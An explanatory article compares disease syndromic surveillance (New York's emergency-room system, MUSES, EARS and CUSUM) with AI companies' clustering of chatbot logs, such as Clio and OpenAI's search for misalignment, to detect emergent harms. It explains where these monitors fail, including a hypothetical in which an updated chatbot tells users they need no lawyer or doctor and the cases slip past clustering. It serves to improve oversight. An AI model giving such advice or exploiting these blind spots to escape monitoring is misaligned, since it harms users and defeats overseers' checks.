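# Finding new harms in AI chat logs: what disease surveillance teaches

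## Two early-warning systems: emergency-room complaints and chatbot conversations

Health departments use syndromic surveillance to notice an outbreak before doctors have diagnosed it. They count early, indirect signs of illness, such as the complaints patients give when they arrive at an emergency department. The practice has been widespread in the United States since about 2001. Since 2024, companies that operate AI chatbots have described something similar for their deployment logs, the stored records of an AI system's conversations and actions in real use. A program groups a large sample of conversations by subject, and staff look through the groups for emergent harms, which are harms that arise in real use and were not already on the developer's list of risks.

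Both systems reuse text from people who weren't trying to report anything to an authority. A patient who says "short of breath" at a reception desk wants treatment, and a person typing to a chatbot wants help with a task. These records arrive quickly and in large numbers, but any single one is weak evidence of a wider problem.

### A day in New York City's system

*Syndromic Surveillance* (Getsova and Rangelova, 2026) describes two ways of learning about disease that are older than syndromic surveillance. In indicator-based surveillance, doctors and laboratories notify the authorities of diseases on a fixed list, using standard case definitions. Event-based surveillance gathers irregular signals from the news, laboratories and websites. Syndromic surveillance instead uses non-specific health data already collected for another purpose, often automatically.

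*Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City* (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) describes the first year of the city's system, which began on 15 November 2001. The system covered 39 emergency departments, which received an average of 6,780 visits a day, about three quarters of the city's emergency visits.

Every day, each hospital sends the health department a file of the previous day's emergency-room visits. Each record covers one visit and lists the date and time, the patient's age, sex and home postcode, and the chief complaint, which is a short free-text reason for the visit. Some hospitals add a visit or record number, but none sends names. An analyst collects and checks the files in the morning and contacts any hospital whose file has not arrived by ten o'clock. In that first year, the whole analysis ran on one laptop.

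A program then scans each chief complaint for strings of letters that belong to a syndrome, a predefined group of symptoms counted together. It must handle misspellings and shorthand such as "SOB", for shortness of breath, which puts a visit in the respiratory syndrome. The program leaves out visits with entries such as "EVAL", which don't describe the illness. Of the four most important syndromes, the department watches respiratory complaints and fever in teenagers and adults, mainly for signs of a biological attack, and diarrhoea and vomiting at all ages, for signs of contaminated food or water.

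The system then runs statistical tests. One compares a syndrome's share of visits across the city over the last one, two or three days with its share over two earlier weeks. Another checks for hospitals or postcodes with more cases than expected from their own recent history. The baseline is the count expected if nothing unusual is happening, and an aberration is a count further from the baseline than chance would usually produce. A signal is the system's report of an aberration for human attention, before anyone has confirmed it.

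The analysis is usually finished by 1 p.m. The analyst reviews it with a medical epidemiologist, a doctor who specialises in how disease spreads, and emails a summary to the programme's staff. If there is a local signal, staff list the patients involved, check for wrongly coded complaints ("denies fever" was once counted as fever) and phone the emergency departments to ask whether they have noticed more such cases. Field staff read medical charts and interview patients only if the concern persists. In its first year, the system detected the arrival of influenza and several citywide waves of stomach illness, but staff could not confirm that any of the local clusters it flagged was an outbreak.

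### Why these systems spread, and what they do now

Early-warning systems for disease existed before 2001. New York set up systems in 1995 to detect waterborne illness, and in 1998 it began monitoring ambulance calls for flu-like illness. In the late 1990s a group at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research and another at Johns Hopkins University were each building electronic systems to detect outbreaks. As Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2021) recount in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*, the two groups began collaborating because they feared a biological attack around 1 January 2000.

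The attacks of 11 September 2001 were followed within weeks by letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people in the United States. Inhaled anthrax at first looks much like influenza, so a doctor who sees one patient may well miss it, and health officials wanted a way to notice a surge of such patients before any laboratory result. Heffernan and colleagues name a second cause, the spread of electronic hospital records, which hospitals had built largely for billing and health departments could now use cheaply. New York's electronic system replaced a labour-intensive effort the city had set up after the attack on the World Trade Center. ESSENCE was introduced in every US military treatment facility, and in 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, adopted it as the standard analysis tool of its National Syndromic Surveillance Program.

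That programme now receives data from more than 7,500 health care facilities, including 85% of US emergency departments, often within 24 hours of a visit, according to CDC's *About NSSP*. It is now used for much more than detecting bioterrorism. Local epidemiologists follow the health effects of storms, drug use and mass gatherings, and they check rumours of outbreaks against the data. The programme also tracks mental health. Nearly half of the mental-health emergency visits it counted in April 2026 concerned anxiety, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Mental health ED visits on the rise in 2026* (2026).

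Burkom and colleagues write that successful users of syndromic surveillance value its statistical alerts more for following known or suspected events than for discovering outbreaks, and never base a response on an alert alone. Getsova and Rangelova call the evidence of added value mixed, and find that the value depends heavily on how a system is designed and whether anyone has the capacity to respond. An AI company that borrows the method should expect it to be useful for tracking trends but less certain to find unknown harms.

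### Clustering conversations: how Clio works

AI developers test a model before release, but only for problems they think of. People use a general-purpose chatbot for almost anything, so much goes untested. The logs could show some of what the tests missed, but they contain private and commercial information and grow by millions of messages a day. In December 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a tool for this problem in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model reads the conversations, and analysts see groups of them. Anthropic built the tool partly to find "unknown unknowns", meaning uses and risks it had not anticipated.

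Clio first has a model answer questions, called facets, about every conversation in a sample. One such question is what task the user wants done. If a user asks for help with a letter to a landlord who has kept a deposit, the answer might be "draft a letter to recover a rental deposit". Ordinary code supplies simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.

Clio then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program groups the embeddings by k-means, which starts by placing a chosen number (k) of centre points among them. It assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the groups settle. Each group is a cluster of conversations with similar embeddings. The letter to the landlord probably ends up in a cluster with other tenancy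 disputes, even if no two users chose the same words.

At this point the clusters are only sets of numbers, so a language model reads sample conversations from each one and writes a title and a short summary. A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Clio uses k-means and a language model again to group them into a hierarchy with a few dozen broad headings at the top. For example, "Assistance writing a dark comedy" falls under "Writing assistance". Analysts can also view the clusters on a map, coloured by size, growth rate or scores from Anthropic's safety filters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on artificial transcripts, Clio put 94% of them under the right broad topic. Several layers of privacy protection, including a minimum number of accounts per cluster, keep personal details out of what analysts ordinarily see.

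Anthropic used Clio to monitor safety during periods of uncertainty. In October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, it ran Clio on a large sample of the conversations in which Claude did so. It did the same with conversations about politics in the months before that year's US elections. In another case, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No individual conversation broke a rule, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. These safety runs skip the minimum cluster sizes, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues treat a cluster as a lead to check, and Anthropic took no automatic action based on clusters alone.

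The published enforcement cases concern spam, explicit role-play, resale of access and political campaigning, all of which Anthropic's rules already covered. They are good evidence that clustering finds patterns invisible in any single conversation, but much weaker evidence that it will find harms nobody had imagined.

By 2026 Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. That spring Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups ask their own questions about samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups received cluster descriptions and counts, but not the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the tool clusters only answers to open-ended facets and tallies multiple-choice and numerical answers.

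### Comparable tools at other companies

The closest parallel is OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), which describes AI judges that search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, assess whether ChatGPT caused the decline, and group the failures they find. Conversations with a decline were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A worsening mood is an early, indirect sign of a problem, so in this respect the method is closer to syndromic surveillance than Clio is.

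*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes Urania, a Google research system that also embeds, clusters and summarises conversations. Urania adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. OpenAI has previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related activity in business accounts and returns limited warnings without revealing the content (Help Net Security, *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*).

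Two other projects publish statistics on how people use chatbots. Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025) covers 37.5 million Copilot conversations, which machine classifiers labelled by topic and intent, according to GeekWire (2025). In its Signals project, OpenAI (2026) sorts ChatGPT messages into fixed categories such as "asking", "doing" and "expressing". Fixed categories can show that a known use is growing, but they would hide a new kind of use by counting it under the nearest existing category or "other".

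### Four neighbouring practices

Conversation clustering is easy to confuse with other ways of watching AI in use, several of which have counterparts in medicine.

A safety classifier is a model that checks one conversation at a time for a specific violation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during a conversation and can steer or stop the reply. They work like a diagnostic test for one disease on one patient. Somebody must define the violation first, and the classifiers can miss a scheme spread over many innocent-looking conversations, like the search-engine spam.

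Adverse-event reports come from people who notice something has gone wrong and notify an authority, as doctors do with the side effects of drugs. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) makes policy recommendations for AI reporting systems. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, legal duties to report existed only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York, and that the two state laws cover only a handful of developers and the most serious events. Reports can reveal harms that no one had listed. But the person affected has to recognise the harm and connect it to the AI, and someone a chatbot has slowly misled may not do either.

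Incident databases collect cases mostly from the news, much as event-based surveillance does for disease. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another. Mengesha and colleagues note that these databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms, because they depend on what journalists cover.

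Investigations of known bad actors begin with a suspect. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Anthropic's investigators compare an account's activity with typical patterns of use, check it against outside data on threats, and monitor hacker forums. Clustering can start without a suspect, though a suspicious cluster may well lead investigators to one.

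### How the parts correspond

| Syndromic surveillance | Conversation clustering |
|---|---|
| Patient visit | Conversation |
| Chief complaint | A model's answer to a facet |
| Syndrome | Cluster |
| Count above its baseline | Large, growing or suspicious cluster |
| Health department | AI company |
| Epidemiologist who reviews signals | Safety staff who review clusters |
| Outbreak | Emergent harm |

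Syndromes and clusters are the least closely matched parts of the two systems. Epidemiologists define a syndrome before the data arrive, whereas a cluster is formed from the data and may have no equivalent in the next run. An AI company also monitors the users of its own product, while a health department monitors patients in hospitals that it mostly does not run.

### Proposals to borrow from public health

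Several researchers have already argued for using public-health methods to monitor AI, mostly for incident databases. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that news reports of incidents can increase because AI causes more harm per use, is used more, or gets more press attention. They propose that expert panels assign each type of incident to one of six phases, from no evidenced occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and mitigated, as health agencies did with the stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. They tested the idea on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. The phases that a statistical model inferred from the news-based database agreed with phases from the mandatory reports barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).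 Experts who read the same data did better, identifying shifts that the model had missed.

Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also wrote that paper, estimate trends in harm and in exposure separately. Exposure is the amount of use, or the number of people, from which cases could arise. A harm that grows faster than its exposure counts as "escalating" if exposure is also growing and "concentrating" if exposure is shrinking. When the data are too poor, the analyst does not classify the harm.

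*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) works from conversations instead of news. It proposes that a model reduce each exchange between a professional and an AI system to eight standard fields, including how well the AI's advice fits the evidence and the applicable policy, so that institutions can see where advice tends to go wrong. The method has had only a small trial so far. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* instead treats exposure to AI as a possible influence on people's health, to be studied as environmental epidemiologists study pollution.

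Exposure is the hardest thing to measure in the incident papers, because outsiders rarely know how many people use a system or for what. A company with deployment logs already has much of that information. It can count all the conversations on a subject as well as the ones that went wrong. This makes it more like New York's health department, which has a daily file of every emergency visit, than a researcher counting news stories.

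## What is counted: fixed categories and groups learned from text

Epidemiologists need a rule for what to count. A case definition gives the criteria, such as symptoms, test results, dates and places, for deciding whether a person counts as a case of a condition. A syndrome definition is a looser rule for data that arrive before any diagnosis. New York's lists of letter strings are syndrome definitions.

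A fixed rule makes counts comparable over time. If a health department uses the same list in March and April, a higher count in April reflects more such patients, a change in how hospitals record them, or chance. But definitions take time to write. Gomes Ferreira, Anžel and colleagues (2026), in *Advocating the potential of artificial intelligence for syndrome discovery*, describe a process of setting the scope, refining the definition and obtaining approvals. They add that countries and agencies often cannot agree on a definition, so each writes its own.

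Someone also has to know about a condition before defining it. In the summer of 2019, an outbreak of lung injuries among people who used e-cigarettes drew national attention in the United States. *E-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury* (Belok, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) recounts how CDC established case definitions for the injury. By February 2020, CDC had received reports of more than 2,600 cases and 68 deaths. The definitions helped officials count the injury but could not have helped anyone discover it.

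A program that groups complaints or conversations by similarity needs no predefined categories, so it can bring together cases of something nobody has named. But the groups have no stable meaning, because their members depend on the sample and the program's settings. An analyst who sees 300 conversations in a group this month may have no earlier count to compare that number with.

### How familiar categories hide a new illness

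According to *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022), predefined syndromes can make a new illness harder to detect in two ways. One syndrome may combine the new cases with a much larger number of ordinary ones, or the new cases may be split among several syndromes. Either way, the outbreak has to grow considerably before any count looks unusual.

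Fixed categories could have hidden the vaping injury. *E-cigarettes and Vaping, Product-use Associated Lung Injury* (Khan, Parlette and Kuntz, 2021) describes seven adolescents who came to an emergency department with it. Five had a cough, five were short of breath and five were vomiting, but these symptoms did not always occur together. A system that files each visit under one syndrome might have counted some of these patients with the many people who had chest infections and others with the many who had stomach bugs.

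Most early attempts to find illnesses outside the predefined syndromes counted individual words. These keyword methods compare how often each word appears in recent complaints with how often it appeared in the past. The street name of a new drug would stand out at once, but so would a new misspelling or an unusual abbreviation. Nobles and colleagues say the resulting false alarms make such methods impractical for daily use. Keyword methods also miss new combinations of familiar words. "Rash" and "bleeding" are both common in an emergency department, so a dozen patients with both might hardly change the total for either word.

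The equivalent for AI logs is string matching. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests searching transcripts for phrases such as "I cannot help with" and standard error messages like "permission denied". This finds refusals and software faults easily, but somebody has to think of the phrase first. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the coordinated abuse schemes Clio found used formats that would have evaded simple string matching, but Clio grouped them because it compares meanings.

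Another approach keeps the list of known diseases and looks for days when those diseases explain the data poorly. Martinez, Rozova and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing*, describe such a system for influenza-like illness. It extracts symptoms from patient reports, estimates how many patients have each disease, and calculates how probable each day's data are. Very improbable data may point to an unknown illness, but the calculation alone does not show what the patients have in common.

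### How MUSES searches for new syndromes

Presyndromic surveillance looks for clusters of similar patients without first assigning them to predefined syndromes. It is the closest public health precedent for clustering chatbot conversations, but little of it exists. Gomes Ferreira and colleagues found 15 studies that used AI to identify syndromes in clinical data, and 13 dealt with syndromes already known. One of the other two is by Nobles and colleagues, who developed a system called MUSES (multidimensional semantic scan) with New York City's health department.

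MUSES first cleans the complaints by correcting common misspellings and replacing diagnosis codes with words. It then fits a topic model, in which each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A stomach-illness topic gives high probabilities to "vomiting" and "nausea" and a very low one to "wrist". The program first assigns each word of each complaint to a topic at random. It then reassigns the words one by one, favouring topics in which the word is already common and topics that are already common in the same complaint. After many passes, words that tend to occur together belong to the same topic.

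MUSES computes 25 topics from historical complaints, and these mostly match common reasons for an emergency visit. Every hour, it holds these topics fixed and fits another 25, called emerging topics, to the complaints from the latest three hours. The words of a complaint such as "vomiting and nausea" mostly go to the historical stomach-illness topic, because that topic already explains them well. The emerging topics therefore represent the words and combinations of words that the historical topics explain badly.

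MUSES next assigns each complaint to its most probable topic and scans for groups of patients with more cases than expected. Each group combines one emerging topic, a period of one to three hours, one hospital or all of them, a continuous range of ages, and males, females or both. The program compares the number of cases in the group (C) with a baseline (B) calculated from the previous 28 days. If C is larger than B, the group's score is

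F = C × ln(C/B) + B − C

and otherwise the score is zero. The score is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the observed count is if the rate of cases has risen, divided by how probable it is if the rate has stayed at its baseline. The program reports the highest-scoring groups, after a test of whether chance could explain them.

The formula also shows how much dilution lowers the score. Suppose ten patients arrive with a new illness and the baseline is one. If all ten share a topic, the score is about 14. If a broad respiratory category merges them with 99 ordinary patients, with a baseline of 100, the score is only about 0.4. If they are split evenly among five narrow topics, with a baseline of 0.2 each, each topic scores about 2.8.

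The program itself can cause this splitting. Maurya, Dyer and colleagues (2016) described the forerunner of MUSES in *Semantic Scan*. They found that a common way of assigning short texts to topics depended so much on its random starting point that it could put identical complaints under different topics, so they replaced it with a procedure that always puts them together. Conversation clustering carries a similar risk because a model may summarise two nearly identical requests in different words, though embeddings reduce this risk.

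### Testing MUSES on hidden illnesses and real records

To test whether a program finds new illnesses, researchers can hide a known one from it. Maurya and colleagues did this with about 340,000 visits to ten hospitals in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They chose a diagnosis and deleted all complaints from patients who had received it, so that the program had no record of it. Then they put some of the complaints back, in the pattern of a simulated outbreak modelled on an airborne anthrax release. They created 100 such outbreaks from the ten most common diagnoses.

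With a limit of one false alarm a month, Semantic Scan detected 92% of the outbreaks and took 4.97 days on average to detect them. Three other topic models detected between 77% and 81% and took 6.05 to 6.44 days. The program detected one simulated outbreak, of sexually transmitted disease, because words such as "bleeding", "discharge" and "infection" now appeared together so often, though each had appeared in earlier complaints. This is good evidence that the method can find an illness it has no record of, provided the patients' complaints resemble one another.

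The New York evaluation used real events that nobody had labelled in advance. Nobles and colleagues ran MUSES and a keyword method on more than 28 million visits to 53 hospitals between 2010 and 2016. Health department staff judged a shuffled set of the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each method, without knowing which method had produced each cluster. They considered 320 of the MUSES clusters and 246 of the keyword clusters meaningful. To find 100 meaningful clusters, a user would have had to look through 159 from MUSES or 225 from the keyword method.

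However, a cluster could count as "meaningful" without being useful. Of the 200 highest-scoring MUSES clusters, 102 were real groups of similar patients that the department had no use for, including 28 clusters of traffic accidents and eight of drunkenness. Staff rated only 26 of the 200 as highly relevant, meaning they might deserve investigation, compared with 17 for the keyword method. The evaluation also could not show how many events both methods had missed. MUSES had an advantage that a live system would lack, because its historical topics came from a sample of the whole period, including months after many of the clusters occurred.

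A second experiment tested a way to keep traffic accidents out of the results. Staff worked through nine months of records from 2016, judging the five highest-scoring clusters a day from each of two versions of MUSES. One version stayed the same, while the other was updated every two weeks using the staff's judgments. If staff marked a cluster "to ignore", its topic joined the fixed topics that the program does not scan. If they marked it "to monitor", its topic also became fixed, but the program scanned it from then on.

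The version with feedback found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for the unchanged version. It showed staff three clusters that resembled ones they had already dismissed, while the unchanged version showed them 78.

Feedback of this kind partly combines the advantages of fixed and learned categories. The program proposes a group, a person decides that it matters, and the group becomes a fixed category that the department can count the same way every day. Eighteen of the 49 relevant clusters came from topics that staff had asked to monitor. Ignoring topics can also hide relevant cases, which the experiment did not measure. If a contaminated drug caused a series of car crashes, the department would probably miss the patients because they would be grouped under the ignored topic for traffic accidents.

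Nobles and colleagues also looked at the week after Hurricane Sandy struck New York on 29 October 2012. The first clusters were about falls and shortness of breath, later ones were about depression and anxiety, and the last were about dialysis and methadone. Storm damage and power cuts had closed outpatient clinics, so their patients went to emergency departments. At the time, the health department's epidemiologists inspected the records by hand, noticed more mentions of "methadone", "dialysis" and "oxygen", and created a new syndrome called "needs medication". MUSES, run on the same period years later, produced similar groups automatically. But the epidemiologists knew when to look because of the hurricane, and most new harms come without such a warning.

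COVID-19 was a harder case because it shares many symptoms with influenza and colds. The researchers expected many of the patients to be assigned to the historical topics. In the records for March to June 2020, at least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters were related to COVID-19, and 32 came from emerging topics. But the earliest of these clusters dates from 17 March, more than two weeks after the city confirmed its first case. So the method could distinguish a large wave of coughs and fevers from past illness, but it might well have missed a small outbreak with the same symptoms.

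The clusters are fairly stable. When the researchers reran MUSES on a random 90% of the visits from March and April 2020, 22 of the 30 highest-scoring clusters reappeared in the top 30.

Topics can also serve as fixed categories from the start. *Using topic modelling for unsupervised annotation of electronic health records* (Noble, Appleton and colleagues, 2021) computed 30 topics from 200,000 notes about dogs written by British vets, then applied them unchanged to 3.5 million notes. During an outbreak of vomiting in the winter of 2019–20, the daily count for one topic rose and fell very closely with the number of stomach cases the vets recorded (a rank correlation of 0.978, where 1 is perfect agreement).

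However, only 28% of the notes fitted any single topic well enough to count. When the researchers inserted artificial outbreaks into the records, the topic counts clearly showed the extra stomach and respiratory cases, but not the extra cases of tumours, itching and kidney disease. Noble and colleagues suggest that notes about tumours match several topics because tumours affect many parts of the body.

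### What Clio's reconstruction test measures

Anthropic tested Clio on invented conversations whose subjects the researchers already knew. Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had a model generate narrower topics within each, then conversations on those topics. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without seeing the categories. The researchers then gave it the 20 categories and had it assign each cluster to the best match. Clio's 94% accuracy is for this last step, where random guessing would have achieved 5%. It achieved 84% on a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, with 18 categories.

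The test shows that Clio can accurately describe the main subjects in a large sample, but it hardly measures whether Clio can find a rare new harm. The average category contained almost 1,000 conversations, and the researchers supplied the right answers for the final step. If 20 of the conversations had concerned a new harm and Clio had misplaced every one, its accuracy would have fallen by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The Allegheny County experiment is a much better test of finding something new, because the program had no record of the illness and the researchers counted how many outbreaks it found and how quickly. A company could run the same kind of test by removing all conversations about one harm from its logs and then putting a small number back.

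Clio is also open to both forms of dilution. K-means assigns every conversation to exactly one cluster, so a few unusual conversations may end up in a large cluster about something else. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping can be poor for rare topics and for conversations that don't fit one category, and that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, which splits its count. When they checked summaries by hand, the most common fault was that summaries of long conversations on many subjects left some subjects out.

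MUSES and Clio also differ in how they handle time. MUSES compares the latest three hours with a model of the past, so an emerging topic is by definition one that this model explains badly. One run of Clio describes the sample an analyst gives it, and gives new uses no more weight than familiar ones. Analysts can still see how a cluster grew or changed within the period the sample covers. In 2026, for example, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, received results from a period that included the release of a new Claude model, so it could compare use before and after the release. But Anthropic draws a new sample from a new period for each outside study, and does not yet support research that follows the same subject over time.

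Clio has something like a case definition, which is the wording of the facet. Anthropic found that a poorly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Its outside research partners first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Such mistakes are easier to find in a hospital, because an epidemiologist who doubts a syndrome definition can look at a patient's chart.

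### Summarising one user's activity

Some harms consist of repetition, so they are invisible in any single conversation. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating false clicks. A reviewer needs to see many of the user's requests together to tell the two apart.

In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic dealt with this problem after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A model first summarizes each interaction, which may include many screenshots, in a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text) that cover what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the possible harm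 and cites typical interactions so that a human reviewer can check it against the originals. Reviewers compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and found 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm.

The model has instructions to flag a list of known harms and anything else that looks clearly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not include, so a model can go beyond its list. But most people would recognise those purchases as dangerous, so this is weaker evidence that the method would catch a harm nobody had thought of. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst real misuse that Sumers and colleagues report was a limited amount of advertising spam.

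The method usually groups interactions by user instead of by subject, so it complements Clio. The search-engine spam that Clio found was spread over many accounts, so it might have been hard to notice in reports on single users.

### A harm spread thinly over many subjects

All these methods would have trouble with the following hypothetical case. Suppose that after an update, a chatbot starts telling a few users that they don't need to consult anyone else. It tells a tenant that a lawyer would be a waste of money, a parent that a doctor doesn't need to see a child's rash, and a shopkeeper that an accountant is unnecessary. A sample of 100,000 conversations contains 200 such cases, and Clio divides the sample into 1,000 clusters by the task the user wanted done.

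On average, each cluster of 100 conversations would contain 0.2 of these cases. Most clusters would have none, and a cluster with one or two would still have an accurate title about tenancy or childhood illness. The cases would be split across clusters and merged with other conversations, as with the tumours in the vets' notes. A fixed list of subjects would do no better, and a keyword search would fail unless the chatbot kept using the same unusual phrase. Summaries of each user's activity would help little if most affected users had received the bad advice only once. OpenAI's search for users whose mood gets worse would also miss many of these users, since they may be pleased to hear that they can save a lawyer's fee.

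MUSES's comparison with the past could help, but only if the analysts applied it to the chatbot's replies instead of the users' requests, and only if the replies resembled one another. It would help more if they also scanned by model version, as MUSES scans by hospital and age. All 200 cases would come from the new version, so an excess too small to see in the total might be visible there.

Clio would find the 200 cases easily if someone asked the right question. With the facet "Does the assistant discourage the user from consulting another person?", they could all fall into one or two clusters, or into a count of "yes" answers. But nobody would ask this without already suspecting the problem. A broader question, such as what a careful expert would object to in the assistant's replies, requires less foresight. Anthropic warns that a model forced to name a problem in every conversation will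 always name one, so the question would need "nothing notable" as a possible answer. Without that option, the 200 cases would be hard to find among 99,800 trivial complaints.

The narrow question becomes useful once a few cases come to light in some other way, such as through a user's complaint. Staff can then use the question as a case definition to count cases in stored conversations from before and after the update, so that both counts measure the same thing.

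## How an unusual rise is recognised

Once staff can count the same thing every day, they need a rule for deciding which counts deserve attention, because counts vary even when nothing is wrong. A hospital that usually sees about 21 patients a day with vomiting will see 24 on some days and 18 on others, and the number of conversations in a cluster varies in the same way.

Any such rule involves three choices. The first is how to calculate the baseline, or expected count, and from which past days. The second is how to measure the distance between today's count and the baseline, usually in units of ordinary day-to-day variation. The third is the threshold, the distance at which the program reports a signal. A lower threshold detects more outbreaks but also produces more false alarms, so comparing two methods means little unless both produce false alarms equally often.

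### EARS: comparing today with the past week

CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) contains some of the simplest and most widely used rules. CDC designed it for temporary surveillance around an event such as the Olympic Games, when a health department has little or no earlier data. After September 2001, many departments began to use it year-round. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) gives the formulas for three of its methods, C1, C2 and C3.

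C1 takes the previous seven days as its baseline:

C1 = (today's count − mean of the previous seven days) ÷ standard deviation of those seven days

The standard deviation measures how far the counts typically lie from their mean. C1 signals when the score is above 3.

Suppose the last seven daily counts were 20, 22, 19, 21, 23, 20 and 22. Their mean is 21. To find the standard deviation, the program squares each day's difference from the mean, adds the squares (12), divides by one less than the number of days (6) and takes the square root, which gives 1.41. If today's count is 26, the score is 5 ÷ 1.41, or about 3.5, and C1 signals. If today's count is 25, the score is about 2.8, and C1 does not signal.

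Seven days of counts are enough to start monitoring but too few to estimate the variation well. If the counts were normally distributed and the program knew their true mean and standard deviation, the score would exceed 3 by chance about once every two years. If the program had to estimate both from seven days, that would happen about once every nine weeks.

C1 also soon stops signalling. Tomorrow, today's count of 26 will be part of the baseline, raising the mean to 21.9 and the standard deviation to 2.3. If tomorrow's count is also 26, the score will fall to 1.8, although just as many people are ill.

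C2 uses the same formula but leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and today. If the count were still 26 the day after tomorrow, C2 would compare it with the original seven days and give a score of 3.5 again.

C3 adds up recent C2 scores, after subtracting 1 from each and counting any negative result as zero:

C3 = the sum of max(0, C2 − 1) for today and the two days before

C3 signals when this sum is above 2. C2 scores of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9 on three successive days are all well below C2's threshold of 3, but they add 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 to the sum, so C3 is 2.4 and signals.

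### How a slow rise escapes

Suppose that after the same seven days the count rises by one a day, to 23, 24, 25 and so on. C1 scores 1.4 on the first day of the rise and 2.0 on the fourth, and never goes higher. After 20 days the count has doubled to 42 and C1 has not signalled, because each day's increase enters the baseline for the next.

Once a steady rise fills the whole baseline, a steeper one does not score higher. Today's count is then four days' growth above the mean, and the standard deviation is 2.16 days' growth, so the score is 4 ÷ 2.16, or 1.85, whether the count grows by one a day or by fifty. Growth of 10% a day, which doubles the count in about a week, scores only 2.1.

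The gap in C2 helps it detect some gradual rises. In the example, C2 just passes 3 on the fourth day of the rise, and it reaches 3.6 when the count grows by 10% a day. But if the count rises by only one a week, C2 is about 0.6, which is too low to add anything to C3, so all three methods could miss a harm that doubled in five months.

The simulations by Fricker and colleagues show the same problem. Among the largest outbreaks, C1 missed more of the long ones than of the short ones. If C1 did not signal early, the outbreak became part of the baseline.

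### CUSUM, regression and scan statistics

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that adds up small excesses over time:

S = max(0, yesterday's S + x − k)

Here x is the number of standard deviations by which today's count exceeds its expected value, and k is an allowance, often 0.5, that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. If the count is one standard deviation above its expected value every day, S grows by 0.5 a day and reaches a threshold of 4 after eight days. A rule that signals only when x exceeds 3 on a single day might never detect this rise. But CUSUM still needs an expected value that does not rise along with the outbreak.

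Regression supplies a better expected value when counts follow the calendar. In England, out-of-hours doctors' services report almost twice as many consultations at weekends as on weekdays, according to Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*. A seven-day baseline mixes the two kinds of day, so an ordinary Saturday looks high, and the large differences within the week inflate the standard deviation and can hide a real rise on a Wednesday. A regression model instead estimates these effects separately:

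expected count = general level + trend + weekday effect + season effect

The version that Fricker and colleagues tested fits a straight-line trend and weekday effects to the previous eight weeks. It has no term for the season, but a straight line can follow most of a seasonal change over eight weeks. Other versions use several years of data and add terms for months and public holidays. The program subtracts the expected count from the actual one, then applies a threshold or a CUSUM to the difference.

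None of these methods takes into account where patients live, so ten extra cases in one neighbourhood can go unnoticed in a citywide total. To find such clusters, New York uses a spatial scan statistic, which Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017) describe in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. The program draws a circle around the centre of each postcode and widens it step by step until it contains 20% of the city's cases of the syndrome. For every circle, it compares the previous day's visits with those of a 14-day baseline. It then repeats the search on 999 randomly generated data sets to see how often chance produces a circle as extreme as the most unusual one in the real data. MUSES searches in a similar way, with hospitals and age ranges instead of circles.

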